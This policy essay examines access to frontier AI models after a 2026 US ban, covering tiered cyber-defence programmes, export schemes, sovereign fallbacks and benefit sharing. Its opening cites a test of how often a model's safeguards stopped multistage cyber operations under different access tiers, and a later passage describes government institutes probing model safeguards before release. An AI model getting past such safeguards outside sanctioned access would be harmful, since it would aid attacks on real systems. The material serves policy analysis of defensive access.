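What a partner can do with a model depends at least as much on its access tier as on the model itself. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports a test in which Claude Opus 5.5 attempted ten multistage cyber operations five times each. With the ordinary safeguards, all 50 attempts ended at the first prompt. With Defense Access, the safeguards interrupted 46 attempts and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, the safeguards interrupted none, and the model completed 34. A security team in the lowest tier can therefore have the same model as a professional testing firm but be unable to do most of the firm's work.

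The US government has played a larger part in Glasswing since it lifted the June ban. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) described the programme's continuing expansion as a collaboration with US government partners. Since October, the government has helped review every new applicant for Specialized Access. Existing Glasswing members moved into that tier without a new review for the models they already used. Anthropic does not say whether officials can veto a foreign applicant, but it would probably not admit one over their objections, because the Commerce Department can reimpose the licence requirement. OpenAI describes only its own checks for Daybreak.

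Neither company promises members continued access. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. OpenAI warns that a contract or purchase does not guarantee access to Daybreak, and approval does not cover every model. For example, its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, keep their standard safeguards for Blue users.

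Both companies also let outsiders benefit from their models without giving them direct access. Customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can have Mythos 5 scan their own code and receive a list of flaws with suggested fixes. Security companies can build the model into their products on similar terms. Under OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), partners such as Accenture, IBM and Cisco use the models on a customer's behalf without giving the customer access. Anthropic reasons that someone who can only receive a patch has little opportunity to steer the model towards an attack. This seems right, and it weakens the case for withholding the defensive results from anyone.

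### Arrangements between governments

The American AI Exports Program gives benefits to American sellers rather than promising to supply allies. The Commerce Department runs it under a presidential order, and the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) set the rules in April. Groups of companies apply to offer a complete package of chips, data systems, models, security and applications. At least 51 per cent of the hardware's value should normally be American. In exceptional cases a foreign company can provide the main hardware or the models, but only in a package for its own country.

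The department received 78 applications and announced its first 33 consortia on 16 November, according to IT之家's *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海*. By then it had renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program, with "SI" standing for "super intelligence". The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* counts 19 lead companies for the 33 consortia, because several lead more than one. A second route opened on 30 November for groups formed for a particular foreign deal, which need to supply only the parts that deal requires.

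A selected group may get introductions to foreign governments, referrals for federal financing and faster review of its export licences. The rules state that selection guarantees neither a licence nor financing. They also don't promise the foreign buyer anything, so Uruguay's health ministry could choose a package from the official catalogue and never receive it because the licence wasn't granted. In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) want the administration to use the programme as economic statecraft instead of approving deals that industry would pursue anyway. If most deals would have happened anyway, the programme adds little to anyone's access.

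Pax Silica is an American-led group focused on secure supply chains for AI, including critical minerals. Kerry counts 24 governments behind its declaration, which also mentions partnering on "strategic stacks". Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* reports that the EU and several European governments signed in late June, while the ban on Anthropic's models was still in force. A week later they still did not have the access to Mythos they had asked for, and the European Commission was hoping for more talks with Anthropic about it.

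Bilateral arrangements can have more practical effect, because the United States can change its licensing rules for one country. Crowell & Moring's *The Month in International Trade* (2026) reports that BIS eased its export controls on the United Arab Emirates on 10 July. Holland & Knight list a licence requirement for the Emirates in the November chip rule, but it exempts preapproved entities. An approved Emirati company is therefore better off than a Malaysian one, which has no such route. But BIS can rewrite these rules, as it did twice for the Emirates within five months. Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister, told Axios that trusted partners should help design the controls, "rather than having something that gets imposed". The EU has been negotiating a technology dialogue with Washington that would include frontier models. In July the two sides were still discussing its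 scope and how often to meet.

National AI security institutes get access to models for testing. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how the American and British institutes tried to break several versions of the safeguards on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release, and found weaknesses that Anthropic then addressed. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to similar evaluations by the American institute in May 2026 (Burg 2026, *Google, Microsoft, xAI Will Allow Government to Vet New AI Models*). These agreements are with individual companies and cover only testing, so they don't give a British hospital, for example, the right to use a model. Britain does benefit from learning about a model's dangers before most other countries.

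### Whether a head start justifies the exclusion

Selective access makes sense if defenders can do useful work before attackers have a similar model. The Glasswing results suggest they can. Partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and Anthropic found another 5,500 in open-source software by October. More than 33,000 of these have been rated high or critical in severity. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher, because only some partners answered its survey.

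Fixing the flaws has gone much more slowly. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports just over 9,300 patches released so far. That equals about 7 per cent of the number of flaws, though the share repaired may be higher because one patch can fix several. Anthropic said in June that checking, disclosing and patching had become the bottleneck. OpenAI's open-source project has a better ratio of patches to flaws so far, but on a much smaller scale. OpenAI's *Daybreak* reports 1,885 issues, 661 patches and 458 patches that the software's maintainers have accepted.

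The Montevideo hospital benefits from this work without being a member. Mythos Preview found a way to take full control of a machine running Linux, the system on most of the world's servers, and the hospital gets the fix with its next update. Poland's cyber agency used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in MikroTik's router software, and MikroTik has since fixed them. This benefit to non-members is probably the best answer to complaints about exclusion, since a few hundred well-placed members can protect millions of organisations.

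Access for selected partners does not protect every system, because nobody in Glasswing will scan a records system that only one hospital uses. Attackers can also study published fixes to work out the original flaw, as the Firefox attacks by GLM-5.3 showed. A hospital that installs updates once a quarter could therefore be in more danger for a few weeks after a partner's discovery than it was before.

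Selective access also depends on members being trustworthy. Anthropic's requirements for the higher tiers are fairly demanding: background checks, devices that the organisation controls, phishing-resistant login methods, and evidence of real testing work. It also logs use to look for abuse. But applicants attest to many of the security controls themselves, and a trustworthy company could still employ a dishonest tester. If each of the roughly 200 Glasswing members filled its 25 places in the Specialized tier, about 5,000 people would have the least restricted access. That risk seems manageable if the monitoring works, and the limits on users are sensible given how much damage someone could do with a stolen account.

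The head start also has to last long enough to be useful. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. The lag of the best open-weight models in October fits that forecast, so the launch partners had a useful head start. The hospital could not apply for Mythos until October, so its head start may be only a couple of months, and an organisation that joins next summer may have none.

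Denying a model to defenders such as hospitals protects nobody once criminals can download a similar one. Anthropic seems to accept this, since it expects hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals to need the most advanced tools. The companies have a stronger case for keeping strict limits on the Specialized tier, where few organisations have a legitimate need and a mistake could stop a power grid.

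### The position of those left outside

Choosing members by the number of people they protect is a reasonable way to fill a limited number of places, but it puts small countries last. Uruguay has about 3.5 million people. An attack that closed its largest hospital would be a national emergency there, but by this measure it would count for much less than a flaw in software that 100 million people use. Most countries had no member in the June expansion, although Anthropic points out that many of the new partners serve countries beyond their own.

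Funding follows a similar pattern. OpenAI has committed $1 billion in subsidised Daybreak access, training and support over six months, starting with the United States, and said in September that it would extend the scheme to partner countries within weeks. The hospital can fill in OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, but an expression of interest guarantees neither eligibility nor funding. Smaller American bodies have also been offered less. StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program* describes credits for state and local governments that covered only publicly available models and were separate from Glasswing.

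The October changes give the hospital a realistic way to get access, if Anthropic supports its country. To get Defense Access, it needs a paid plan, a business registration number, multi-factor login and access keys that it replaces every week. From 15 December it will also need phishing-resistant login and will have to stop using long-lived keys. Two people can manage that, but they have other work, and many hospitals have nobody to do it. Buying a product from a security company that already has access is probably easier.

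That option makes the hospital dependent on its supplier's relationship with the developers. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that the two companies help decide which defenders can use the most advanced capabilities. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were Glasswing launch partners and are also in OpenAI's partner programme. A small security firm in Montevideo may know the hospital's systems better than either company does, but it will struggle to compete if it is still waiting for approval.

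Rejected applicants have little recourse. Anthropic lets them reapply after seven days, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offers an independent appeal. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*, a user describes losing approved access through a fault that OpenAI acknowledged, reapplying as instructed, and being found ineligible. Support staff said they could not change the result. This is one person's account, but nothing in the published terms would have prevented what it describes.

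Governments outside the schemes worry more about politics. Axios describes the administration's restrictions as part of a transactional approach to alliances, in which partners have to show how they help the United States win the AI race. The June ban is weak evidence for this, because it applied to allies and rivals alike. The order in which access was restored is stronger evidence. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), the exemption of 26 June covered about 100 American organisations on an unpublished list. Allied governments had to wait. Officials may have had good security reasons for starting at home, but without published criteria, an ally that is still waiting can't tell whether the delay is due to a security concern or a trade dispute.

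Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) predicts that different allies will get different versions of American models, some of them delayed, limited or revocable. It proposes that Washington tell allies what determines their level of access and when it can restrict that access, and protect them against abrupt withdrawal. In return, allies would accept common security standards, report incidents and limit onward transfers. Japan or Britain could probably negotiate something like this. The Netherlands can bargain with its chipmaking machines and the Gulf states with capital and energy, but Uruguay has much less to offer, and a hospital there would still depend on what American companies chose to sell it.

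## How a country can make its access dependable

Countries that depend on American AI models learned in June 2026 that an alliance with the United States did not protect their access. Britain lost Fable 5 when everyone else did, although its AI Security Institute had helped to test the model before release. A member of the House of Lords said in a debate on 16 June that the Trump administration had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to comply (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A hospital or bank can't replace a supplier in that time, so it has to arrange any protection beforehand.

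Access is assured if the supplier and its government cannot withdraw it at will, or if the user can withstand losing it. Merely having access today is much weaker, as Anthropic's customers found on 12 June. Assured access requires far less than self-sufficiency, which would mean a country making its own chips and training its own frontier models. Neither the United States nor China is self-sufficient in this sense.

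To make its access to AI dependable, a country would have to decide which uses can't stop and which can, as hospitals already do with electricity. A hospital with a diesel generator can keep its operating theatres lit during a power cut without owning a power station, because less urgent work such as laundry can wait.

### What allied governments asked for

The European Commission objected to being treated like a rival. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that US export controls "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, who leads the Commission's digital policy, called Europe an economic opportunity and not a security risk (Newman, *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). The Commission still joined Pax Silica on 25 June (European Commission, *Commission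 signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026).

President Macron raised the ban with President Trump's delegation at the G7 summit in Evian, which France hosted. Newsday (2026) reports that he called the ban a "strictly nationalist" reaction and warned that American AI companies could lose value if access went on and off like a light switch. In his closing remarks, published as *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic* (2026), he said that democracies had agreed to work on a platform for common standards and cyber security, with a ministers' meeting planned for September. France also wanted a fallback, and on the same day the economy minister, Roland Lescure, told parliament that the government would add 650 million euros to its France 2030 investment plan for research, infrastructure and companies, according to the Assemblée nationale's official record, *Accès à Fable 5*.

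The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports, citing an unnamed source, that Downing Street pressed the White House for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance". The minister in the Lords debate said only that the government was in touch with Washington. She described a longer-term plan to invest £1.6 billion, £500 million of it directly in British AI companies and £1.1 billion in hardware, so that Britain has technologies "no one else can do without".

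Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, blamed over-reliance on a few models. He told reporters that nobody had done anything wrong yet, but "we will have done something wrong if we just accept this" and fail to diversify (Bloomberg Government, *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models*, 2026).

India asked the United States to assure it that its access to AI would not be cut off abruptly, and says it received this assurance. S. Krishnan, the most senior civil servant in India's IT ministry, said that "we can't have abrupt cutoffs", according to Open Magazine's *US, India Working on Structured Framework for Safe Rollout*. Deccan Chronicle's *US Assures India AI Access Won't Be Cut Off* reports that, by his account, the United States replied that access, once provided, would not end. Only the Indian side has described this assurance. Jacob Helberg, the American official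 in charge of Pax Silica, spoke publicly of a "gradual, measured approach" and did not answer The National's questions about Anthropic (*At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives*, 2026).

When Krishnan announced the assurance on 25 June, Indian customers had been without Fable 5 for almost two weeks. The assurance also did not help with Mythos 5, which India had never had. *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (Gupta, 2026) reports that the ministry was testing critical code with other models, which Krishnan said had 60 to 70 per cent of Mythos's capability. He didn't say how he had measured that.

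No reported term of the later agreements obliges the United States to keep supplying anything. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* reports that 35 economies signed a Pax Silica statement on AI in June, and that critics call the initiative non-binding and centred on the United States. The signatories committed themselves to pro-growth policies over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). On 15 November the United States and nine partners, including Britain, India and Singapore, signed the San Francisco Declaration, which calls for fewer excessive dependencies and more diversified supply chains, according to News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). The passages quoted in The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026) concern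 theft, illicit transfer and acquisition by hostile actors. On the day Singapore signed the declaration, the Commerce Department released the rule that requires licences for chips sent there.

### Six layers of protection

Most of these governments want both a promise from the US government and a domestic fallback. Woodward and Rogoyski combine the two in a six-layer strategy and give rough national cost estimates for several of the layers.

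| Layer | Loss it protects against | Cost to a country | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiated guarantees | A sudden cut-off by the supplier's government | Mostly political, such as limits on working with China | Everything, if that government breaks its word |
| Computers under domestic control | Loss of a foreign hosted service | Tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars | Spare parts and the next generation of chips |
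| Open-weight fallback | Loss of a closed model | A few million dollars to adapt a model to local needs | New versions, and tasks that need the best closed model |
| Pooled regional capacity | Being too small to buy enough alone | Billions at the European Union's scale | Imported chips, and disputes over who goes first |
| Skilled people | Being unable to judge, adapt or run a model | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Staff who leave for better-paid jobs abroad |
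| Basic cyber security | Attacks through ordinary weaknesses, whether or not AI carries them out | Depends on the state of existing systems | Every use of AI other than defence |

Several layers are of little use alone, since downloaded weights need computers to run on and the computers need staff. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise important organisations to use at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different producer states, to keep an open-weight model in their own country as well, and to practise switching to it. Practice probably costs the least of these measures and is the easiest to neglect, but without it an organisation may learn only during a cut-off that its software was written for one company's model. In a June 2026 memorandum, the US president similarly instructed national security agencies to adapt models from diverse suppliers and to keep operational control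 of their systems.

The open-weight fallback should run on the user's own machines, or at least on machines in the user's country. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports from July that the US government was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, a move that Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others publicly opposed. If American cloud companies had to stop hosting such models, a ministry that rented servers from one of them could lose both its main model and its fallback because of decisions by the US government.

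Small countries can afford more computing power if they pool their money, but they still depend on American chips. The European Union's InvestAI programme aims to raise 200 billion euros, partly for four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 processors each. Five would have about 500,000 in total, fewer than the 550,000 in SpaceXAI's Colossus 2. The EU would import all the processors and pay roughly twice the American price for electricity. Members also need to agree in advance how to share the machines in an emergency, because a cut-off would affect them all at once.

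Skilled staff are useful whichever model a country ends up with. They can check a replacement model before a hospital relies on it, and set limits on what it may do. Keeping them is difficult. The French AI and Digital Council, which advises the French government, admits in *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) that France has very few jobs at the frontier of AI, although it sees a chance to recruit foreign developers in America whom the June ban affected.

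Woodward and Rogoyski would fund basic cyber security before any model training. Attackers who use AI still mostly get in through unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services. In 2022, well before today's models, ransomware forced Costa Rica to declare a national emergency. A country in that position needs backups and updates more than Mythos. India's ministry seems to agree, since it is asking government departments to spend at least 15 per cent of their IT budgets on cyber security.

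### What national programmes buy

Kerry counts 46 countries that fund sovereign AI projects, but those that spend the most have not gained the most independence. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United Arab Emirates has put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024. It has its own family of open-weight models, Falcon, and plans to build a five-gigawatt data centre campus with the United States. In return, it accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. Saudi Arabia's state company HUMAIN, with more than $100 billion in planned investment, is taking the same course. Both countries will have a great deal of computing power, but the US government will have a say in how they use it.

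Britain has set a more modest goal, and the government states in Hansard's *Sovereign AI Fund* (2026) that its fund is not designed to replace foreign cloud providers or make the country self-sufficient. Britain's public AI computing capacity grew about tenfold in a year, largely because of the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol, which draws only 3 or 4 per cent as much power as a frontier training cluster. British companies are using Isambard-AI to train an open-weight national model that they plan to release in late 2026.

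Other countries focus on a particular need. India supports models such as Sarvam, which is trained on Indian languages for uses like health and education. Kenya offers foreign partners geothermal power for data centres, which brings in investment but leaves the country reliant on the partners' platforms and hardware. Japan funds selected domestic models and computers as a fallback while staying in global supply chains. Japan's programme probably comes closest of the three to assured access, because it is designed for the possibility of losing a foreign supplier.

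### The cost of running a large model at home

The open-weight layer is cheaper than the size of the best models suggests. Take a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the size of Kimi K3, and suppose that the user stores each parameter in 4 bits, or half a byte. The following calculation shows the smallest set of machines that could hold it:

- The weights take up 2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes.
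- An Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, and 1,400 ÷ 141 = 9.9, so the weights alone need ten chips.
- Servers usually hold eight chips, so the user buys two servers with 16 chips and 2,256 gigabytes between them.
- That leaves about 850 gigabytes for the text the model is working on, which takes up memory for every user at once.

Woodward and Rogoyski's price for a 100,000-chip cluster works out at $30,000 to $50,000 per installed chip, so the two servers would cost between $480,000 and $800,000. A small buyer gets no bulk discount, so a million dollars is a safer budget. The pair would draw 21 to 29 kilowatts, scaling down from the power needs of the same cluster.

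Two servers would be enough for a specialist team, such as analysts checking government code, but not for a national health service. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for Kimi K3, which would cost $1.9 million to $3.2 million at the same prices, and a careful operator would want a second set in another building. The user would also have to pay for engineers, security and replacement chips. These costs explain why Woodward and Rogoyski's estimate for a whole country is so much higher. A government that spent $50 million on chips alone could buy almost twenty 64-chip clusters but would have no staff to run them.

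Training a frontier model costs far more than the two servers. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates of hundreds of millions of dollars per model in 2026 and one to three billion by late 2027, though these come partly from a consultancy and are very uncertain. Even if training cost only $100 million, the servers would cost less than one per cent of that. The comparison slightly favours the servers, because their owner still depends on someone else to train and publish the model.

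The servers would also depend on American policy, at least when the country buys them. Under the November chip rule, Uruguay could probably buy them without a licence, but Malaysia would need one.

### What would make a guarantee credible

A developer can promise a hospital six months' notice, but an export order overrides that promise. Woodward and Rogoyski still recommend asking for notice and transition clauses. They are right, because notice is useful when a developer retires a model or changes its prices, which is much more likely than another letter from the Commerce Secretary.

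Only the government can make a promise that binds the government. Woodward and Rogoyski propose assurances like those states already negotiate for energy and defence supplies: published criteria for restrictions, consultation beforehand, exemptions for allies, and remedies. They would also add enforceable continuity guarantees and fallback purchase rights to the packages of chips, cloud services and models that the United States is promoting abroad. The Indian lawyer Nikhil Narendran told Gupta that India should ask for "allied-tier treatment", or at least a transparent framework for trusted partners, rather than settle for discretionary access.

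Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made a weaker offer at the G7. CEPA reports that he proposed privileged access for trusted partners, and objects that Washington could grant or remove this privilege at will.

Consultation would help least in the most serious cases. Two weeks' warning would have let a British bank move its work to another model in June, but no government will promise to leave a model it considers dangerous running that long. Any agreement would have an emergency exception, and Lutnick would presumably have used it. An exemption for allies would be more useful if the developer could identify allied users, which Anthropic could not do in June.

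The dependability of access also depends on what American officials can do short of a ban. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the United States has neither a trusted, standard process for judging the risks of frontier models nor proportionate remedies when it finds a problem, so it resorts to blunt measures. A commitment to try narrower measures first, such as blocking one dangerous function, might therefore protect foreign customers better than a notice period. Washington would also give up less by making this commitment, since American customers lost the models in June as well.

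Escrow could protect a customer's access to a model from a later government order. Software buyers sometimes require a seller to deposit its source code with a third party, which hands the code over if the seller fails. A developer could deposit a model's weights on similar terms, to be released if a government cut off the service. Woodward and Rogoyski do not propose this, and it has serious problems. An American escrow agent would have to obey the same order as the developer. If the agent were in Geneva, the US government could treat the deposit itself as an export and forbid it. Developers would hesitate to leave their most valuable asset with an outsider, and a customer who received the weights in an emergency would run the model without the developer's monitoring. Escrow might work for a previous-generation model, but a customer could often use an open-weight model instead.

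Hosting the service in the user's own country helps less than people expect. The French AI and Digital Council thinks local hosting could give France some leverage in negotiations, but says it would not prevent a cut-off. *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (Oxford Martin School, 2026) reports that Britain hosts about 4 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only about 0.1 per cent, because foreign cloud companies run most of the machines through their own control software. If those companies or their governments restricted access, the servers would still be in Britain but might be unusable. Local hosting can keep patient records in the country, but that is a separate problem from keeping access to the service.

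Mutual dependence can protect a country's access without a court to enforce it, because the United States would think harder about cutting off a country that could do serious damage in return. Macron made a commercial version of this argument in Internazionale's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* (2026), saying that nobody will buy American AI if they fear it could be switched off at any moment. Gupta reports industry estimates that India is Anthropic's second-largest market by use. Other countries control things that AI developers need. Woodward and Rogoyski mention the Dutch company ASML's lithography machines and TSMC's factories in Taiwan. Britain is trying to create something comparable with its hardware plan.

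Mutual dependence did not stop the June ban, which cut off the Netherlands and Taiwan along with everybody else. It may have helped end the ban sooner, although Anthropic's new safeguards and complaints from American customers explain that at least as well. Threats of retaliation are also hard to carry out. If the Netherlands withheld lithography machines, it would hurt ASML, TSMC and every country that buys TSMC's chips, even though the model might be back in a fortnight. Mutual dependence probably works better against a long cut-off than a short one, and better for a group of countries than for one. A country with nothing comparable to withhold, such as Uruguay, has to rely on its fallback.

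Europe has faced this problem before with satellite navigation. The United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that assurances of continued access are never fully credible, and warn of equally expensive duplication in AI. A European frontier model would be a worse investment in one respect, because it could fall behind within months, while a navigation satellite does much the same job for many years.

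### The nuclear fuel bank

Countries with nuclear power stations have a similar worry, and they have an international reserve to insure against it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) owns about 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, the material for ordinary reactor fuel, at a plant in Kazakhstan. That is enough for one full load of fuel in a large reactor. Donors including the United States, the European Union and a private American foundation contributed about $150 million. A member state that complies with the IAEA's inspection rules can buy from the reserve at market prices if a disruption leaves it unable to get fuel any other way.

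The bank makes access more dependable in two ways that an AI agreement could copy. The material is outside the supplier's control before a dispute begins. The conditions for getting it are also public, so a state that loses its supplier can find out whether it qualifies without asking that supplier's government. By contrast, the American officials who restored Mythos 5 to some organisations in June used an unpublished list.

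A bank of frontier models would be harder to set up and run than a uranium bank. Uranium can be stored for years and is interchangeable between suppliers, so a stock from 2019 is still useful, whereas a model from 2019 would be obsolete. A reactor also runs for a year or more between refuellings, which gives its owner time to apply to the bank if a supplier cuts it off, but a hosted model stops working as soon as the supplier withdraws access.

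The dangers also differ. Low-enriched uranium needs much further enrichment before it can be used in a bomb, and inspectors can count it. A model that finds software flaws is already dangerous, and a state that received a copy could make others that no inspector would ever see. But because models can be copied, one country's withdrawal would leave no less for the next, so a model bank, unlike the uranium bank, could help every member in the same week.

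The nearest practical equivalent would be a shared archive of open-weight models, with computers that members could use during a cut-off. OpenAI and Anthropic would not have to deposit anything, and members could replace the models as better ones came out. The weights would be useless to a country that had nowhere to run them, just as the uranium is useless until a factory turns it into fuel rods. The archive's models would also be no better than those developers had chosen to publish.

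### Whether sovereign AI buys second-rate models

Critics of sovereignty programmes object that governments are paying for models nobody would choose to use. Lord Tarassenko told the House of Lords that the Alan Turing Institute, which he advises, could lead a team to train a British model for "millions of pounds, not billions of dollars". At that price, the model would almost certainly be weaker than ones anyone can download for free, though it might be trained with more care for copyright. The minister committed only to looking into it. France's additional 650 million euros is only about what one or two frontier models cost to train, and the government is dividing it among research, infrastructure and companies.

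Singapore questions how much it needs frontier models. Its digital ministry, MDDI (2026), told parliament in July that frontier access helps with specific tasks such as advanced research and cyber security, but that these make up a small share of demand. The ministry said capable models were already available for most other work, and that Singapore would keep access to several providers. This is sensible for a small, rich country, though it depends on those providers not all failing at once.

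Woodward and Rogoyski reply that a weaker model, which they call "a floor, not parity", can still be worth having. Much defensive work, such as sorting through security logs, deciding which patches to install first and reviewing code, doesn't need the best model. Singapore's answer supports this reply as much as the objection, because if few tasks need a frontier model, a modest fallback can protect most of them.

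The French AI and Digital Council has a more ambitious reply. It thinks France and Europe would be taking a risk if they built only applications and left the underlying models to others. This is a fair point, particularly about open-weight models, because a country that only downloads them has no alternative if developers stop publishing. But it is a much better argument for a joint effort than for forty-six separate ones. Popa-Fabre, Prud'homme and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, argue that a partnership of such countries could produce frontier models.

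The objection is therefore strong against a national model meant to compete with Claude or Kimi, but weak against servers, staff and adapting existing models. Governments could make this difference clearer by naming the services each project would keep running if access were cut off. In a country the size of Uruguay, two servers, a downloaded model and a few people who have practised using them would probably help hospitals more than a national model would.

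## Sharing the benefits of AI with other countries

A country can gain from AI without access to any model. If an American company used a frontier model to find a better malaria drug, a clinic in Malawi that could afford the drug could treat patients with it without using AI itself. Access to a model also does not guarantee that a country gains much from AI. According to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), a medical AI tool in Nigeria recommended far too many laboratory tests because its developers had trained it on data from high-income countries.

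Benefit sharing covers deliberate efforts to spread the gains from AI or speed them up. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a study from the research organisation GovAI, identifies three motives for it. Some supporters want poorer countries to grow faster, others want those countries to develop and regulate technology for themselves, and governments of countries that produce AI may want allies, customers and support for their own rules. These motives can conflict. For example, a country that comes to rely on American models loses some independence, but officials in Washington may consider that reliance a success.

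### Resources, access and profits

Dennis and colleagues classify proposals by what the donor would share.

| Approach | How it works | Who pays | Security risk | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development resources | Shared computers, cloud credits, training for staff, open datasets | Donor governments, international bodies, foundations or companies | Someone could use the resources to build a dangerous model | Each resource is of little use without the others |
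| Access to models | Subsidies, lower prices in poorer countries, open-weight releases | Governments or developers | More people could misuse capable models, and nobody can recall published weights | Many people lack the connections, devices or skills to use a model well |
| Profits | Company pledges, taxes that fund aid, or a global fund that owns shares | Shareholders, or taxpayers in producer states | Small, though a recipient could spend the money on chips | Companies and governments have little incentive to pay |

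States could share computers as they share equipment at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. A donor could also give cloud credits, which pay for time on a cloud company's chips. Credits are safer for the donor because the cloud company can look for dangerous training runs and close an account, but the risk of closure makes them less dependable for the recipient. Skilled staff are harder to share than chips because they can leave. Dennis and colleagues cite a report that in 2022 only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India stayed there.

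The most obvious way to share access is to lower its price. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, which was at least a fifth of the average monthly income in a low-income country. Dennis and colleagues suggested charging less in poorer countries, as Netflix and Microsoft do, but noted that no leading developer did so and that people elsewhere could disguise their location to get the lower price. In August 2025 OpenAI launched a cheaper plan, ChatGPT Go, in India for 399 rupees (less than $5) a month. OpenAI presumably expects to make money from Indian customers eventually, so this kind of sharing may not need a donor.

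Government subsidies have been small. The Export-Import Bank of the United States, which finances purchases of American goods, authorised nearly $8 million for foreign purchases of American AI between January 2020 and September 2023. That would buy about three of the 64-chip clusters that Moonshot recommends for running Kimi K3.

Profit sharing gives recipients the most freedom because they can spend the money on whatever they need. It can also help people whom AI harms, such as a call-centre worker in Manila who loses a job to a model that nobody in the Philippines uses. The World Bank reports that on one large freelance platform, jobs outsourced to developing countries fell by 39 per cent in 2025. However, some studies suggest that AI could increase outsourcing by making workers more productive.

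The best-known proposal is the Windfall Clause of 2019, under which AI companies would promise to donate part of their profits above a very high threshold. Dennis and colleagues say this threshold might be a tangible fraction of the world's economic output. World output is more than $110 trillion a year, so even a threshold of 0.1 per cent would exempt a company until its annual profits passed $110 billion. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is close to that. The clause would therefore apply only if a company became extraordinarily rich, and it would provide no money to poorer countries such as Malawi this year.

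Companies would sign the clause before they had such profits, and Dennis and colleagues think companies are more likely to pay if the promise is legally binding from the start. OpenAI's experience supports this. It once capped investors' returns, with anything above the cap going to its non-profit parent, but removed the cap when it restructured in October 2025.

Governments could share the benefits of AI by taxing AI profits and increasing foreign aid. They already have the tax offices and aid agencies to do this, but they may lack the political will. In 2023 only five of 31 wealthy donor countries exceeded the United Nations target of giving 0.7 per cent of national income. Another proposal is for a public fund to buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends internationally. The fund would have the most money to distribute when AI was most profitable, which may also be when AI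 was displacing the most workers.

### Who uses AI now

People in richer countries use AI much more than people in poorer ones, but the size of the gap depends heavily on what researchers count. Microsoft estimates the share of working-age people who use any generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images or other content, and 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026) reports its latest figures. The World Bank has estimated the share of internet users who use ChatGPT and has also surveyed businesses.

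| Measure | Source | Richer countries | Poorer countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working-age people using generative AI, second quarter of 2026 | Microsoft, reported by 凤凰网 | 28.8% in the Global North | 16.2% in the Global South |
| Internet users who had adopted ChatGPT, April 2025 | World Bank | Nearly 25% in high-income countries | 5.8% in upper-middle-income, 4.7% in lower-middle-income and 0.7% in low-income countries |
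| Firms with 5 to 19 workers using AI chatbots, 2026 | World Bank | About 25% in the United States | About 20% on average in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand |

The survey of firms found a surprisingly small gap, but it left out unregistered businesses and those with fewer than five workers. In low-income and lower-middle-income countries, more than half of workers are self-employed, so the survey missed the businesses where most people earn their living.

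Microsoft's averages also hide large differences, because the Global South includes both middle-income countries such as Brazil and the very poorest. Its estimates come mainly from computers running Windows and from its own products. The Straits Times' *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026) notes that the estimates only partly capture use on Apple devices and that the data for Russia, Iran and China are incomplete.

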